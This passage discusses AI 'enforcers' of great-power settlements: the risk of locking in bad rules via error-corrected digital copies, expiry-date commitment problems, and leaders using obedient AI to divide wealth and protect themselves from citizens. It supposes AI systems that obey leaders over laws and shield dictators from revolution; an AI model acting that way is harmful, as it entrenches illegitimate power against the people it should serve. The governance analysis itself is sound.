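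Forethought suggests that the two powers could grow at a similar pace, keep a rough balance and punish each small breach as it occurred. That would give them time to develop an enforcer, provided that no single breach could be decisive. They could also begin with agreements that expired after some years or covered only certain resources. At present, the leading power looks likely to be ready to dominate before an enforcer is ready to stop it, because companies earn billions by making AI more capable and neither government has announced plans for a jointly owned AI with weapons.

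### If the rules turn out to be wrong

An AI enforcer could keep applying a settlement's rules long after the people who wrote them had died. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), published by Forethought, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that an institution run by AGI could store a detailed statement of its goals and pursue them for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The institution would need enough power to defend itself, which it could have if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up.

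Digital copying lets an institution preserve its rules with very few errors. Suppose it keeps three copies and regularly corrects any copy that disagrees with the other two. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of an error in a particular place between checks, the chance that at least two are wrong there is about three in a trillion. More copies would lower the chance further. The same process would also preserve any bad rules.

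A rule that looks sensible can still be terrible. If the great powers of 1900 had built a machine to defend all existing borders forever, it would have kept India and most of Africa under European rule. An AI that protected today's governments from every armed challenge might likewise protect a dictator from a revolution.

The parties could limit the enforcer to weapons and leave culture, religion and domestic politics open. They could also allow amendments. But if every party had to agree to a change, whoever benefited from a bad rule could block it. If changes were easy, the parties could rely less on the enforcer's promises.

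An expiry date would bring back the commitment problem. As the date approached, the side that expected to be stronger afterwards would have less reason to renew. A long but limited term still seems wiser than a permanent agreement, because people would learn a lot about AI in the first 20 years. But it would work only if both sides were still strong enough at the end to refuse bad terms.

### If leaders make the deal for themselves

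A settlement reflects the interests of whoever controls force when the parties sign it. If the AI systems obey presidents and party leaders instead of laws, those leaders could agree to divide the world's wealth among themselves and have the enforcer protect the arrangement. Such a settlement would keep peace between their countries while leaving their citizens with nothing.

As AI replaced soldiers, officials and workers, rulers would need their people less and have less reason to grant them rights. Foreign rivalry would still give a ruler some reason to keep the country strong and its people loyal, but a permanent peace with the other rulers would remove that reason. The permanence that makes an AI enforcer attractive could therefore make it more dangerous to the people it was supposed to protect.

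As a partial answer, *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that states could agree to forbid their AI agents from supporting coups. It builds on earlier proposals for AI that refuses illegal orders at home. A settlement could also guarantee citizens some rights and a share of the new wealth, and let countries other than the two leading powers inspect the enforcer's instructions.

Leaders would have to accept these limits while they still depended on other people. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty, so senators could reject one that left citizens unprotected. In China, the Communist Party controls the body that ratifies treaties, so pressure would have to come from within the party or from the other signatories. An American president who wanted the same deal as Xi would have little reason to apply that pressure.
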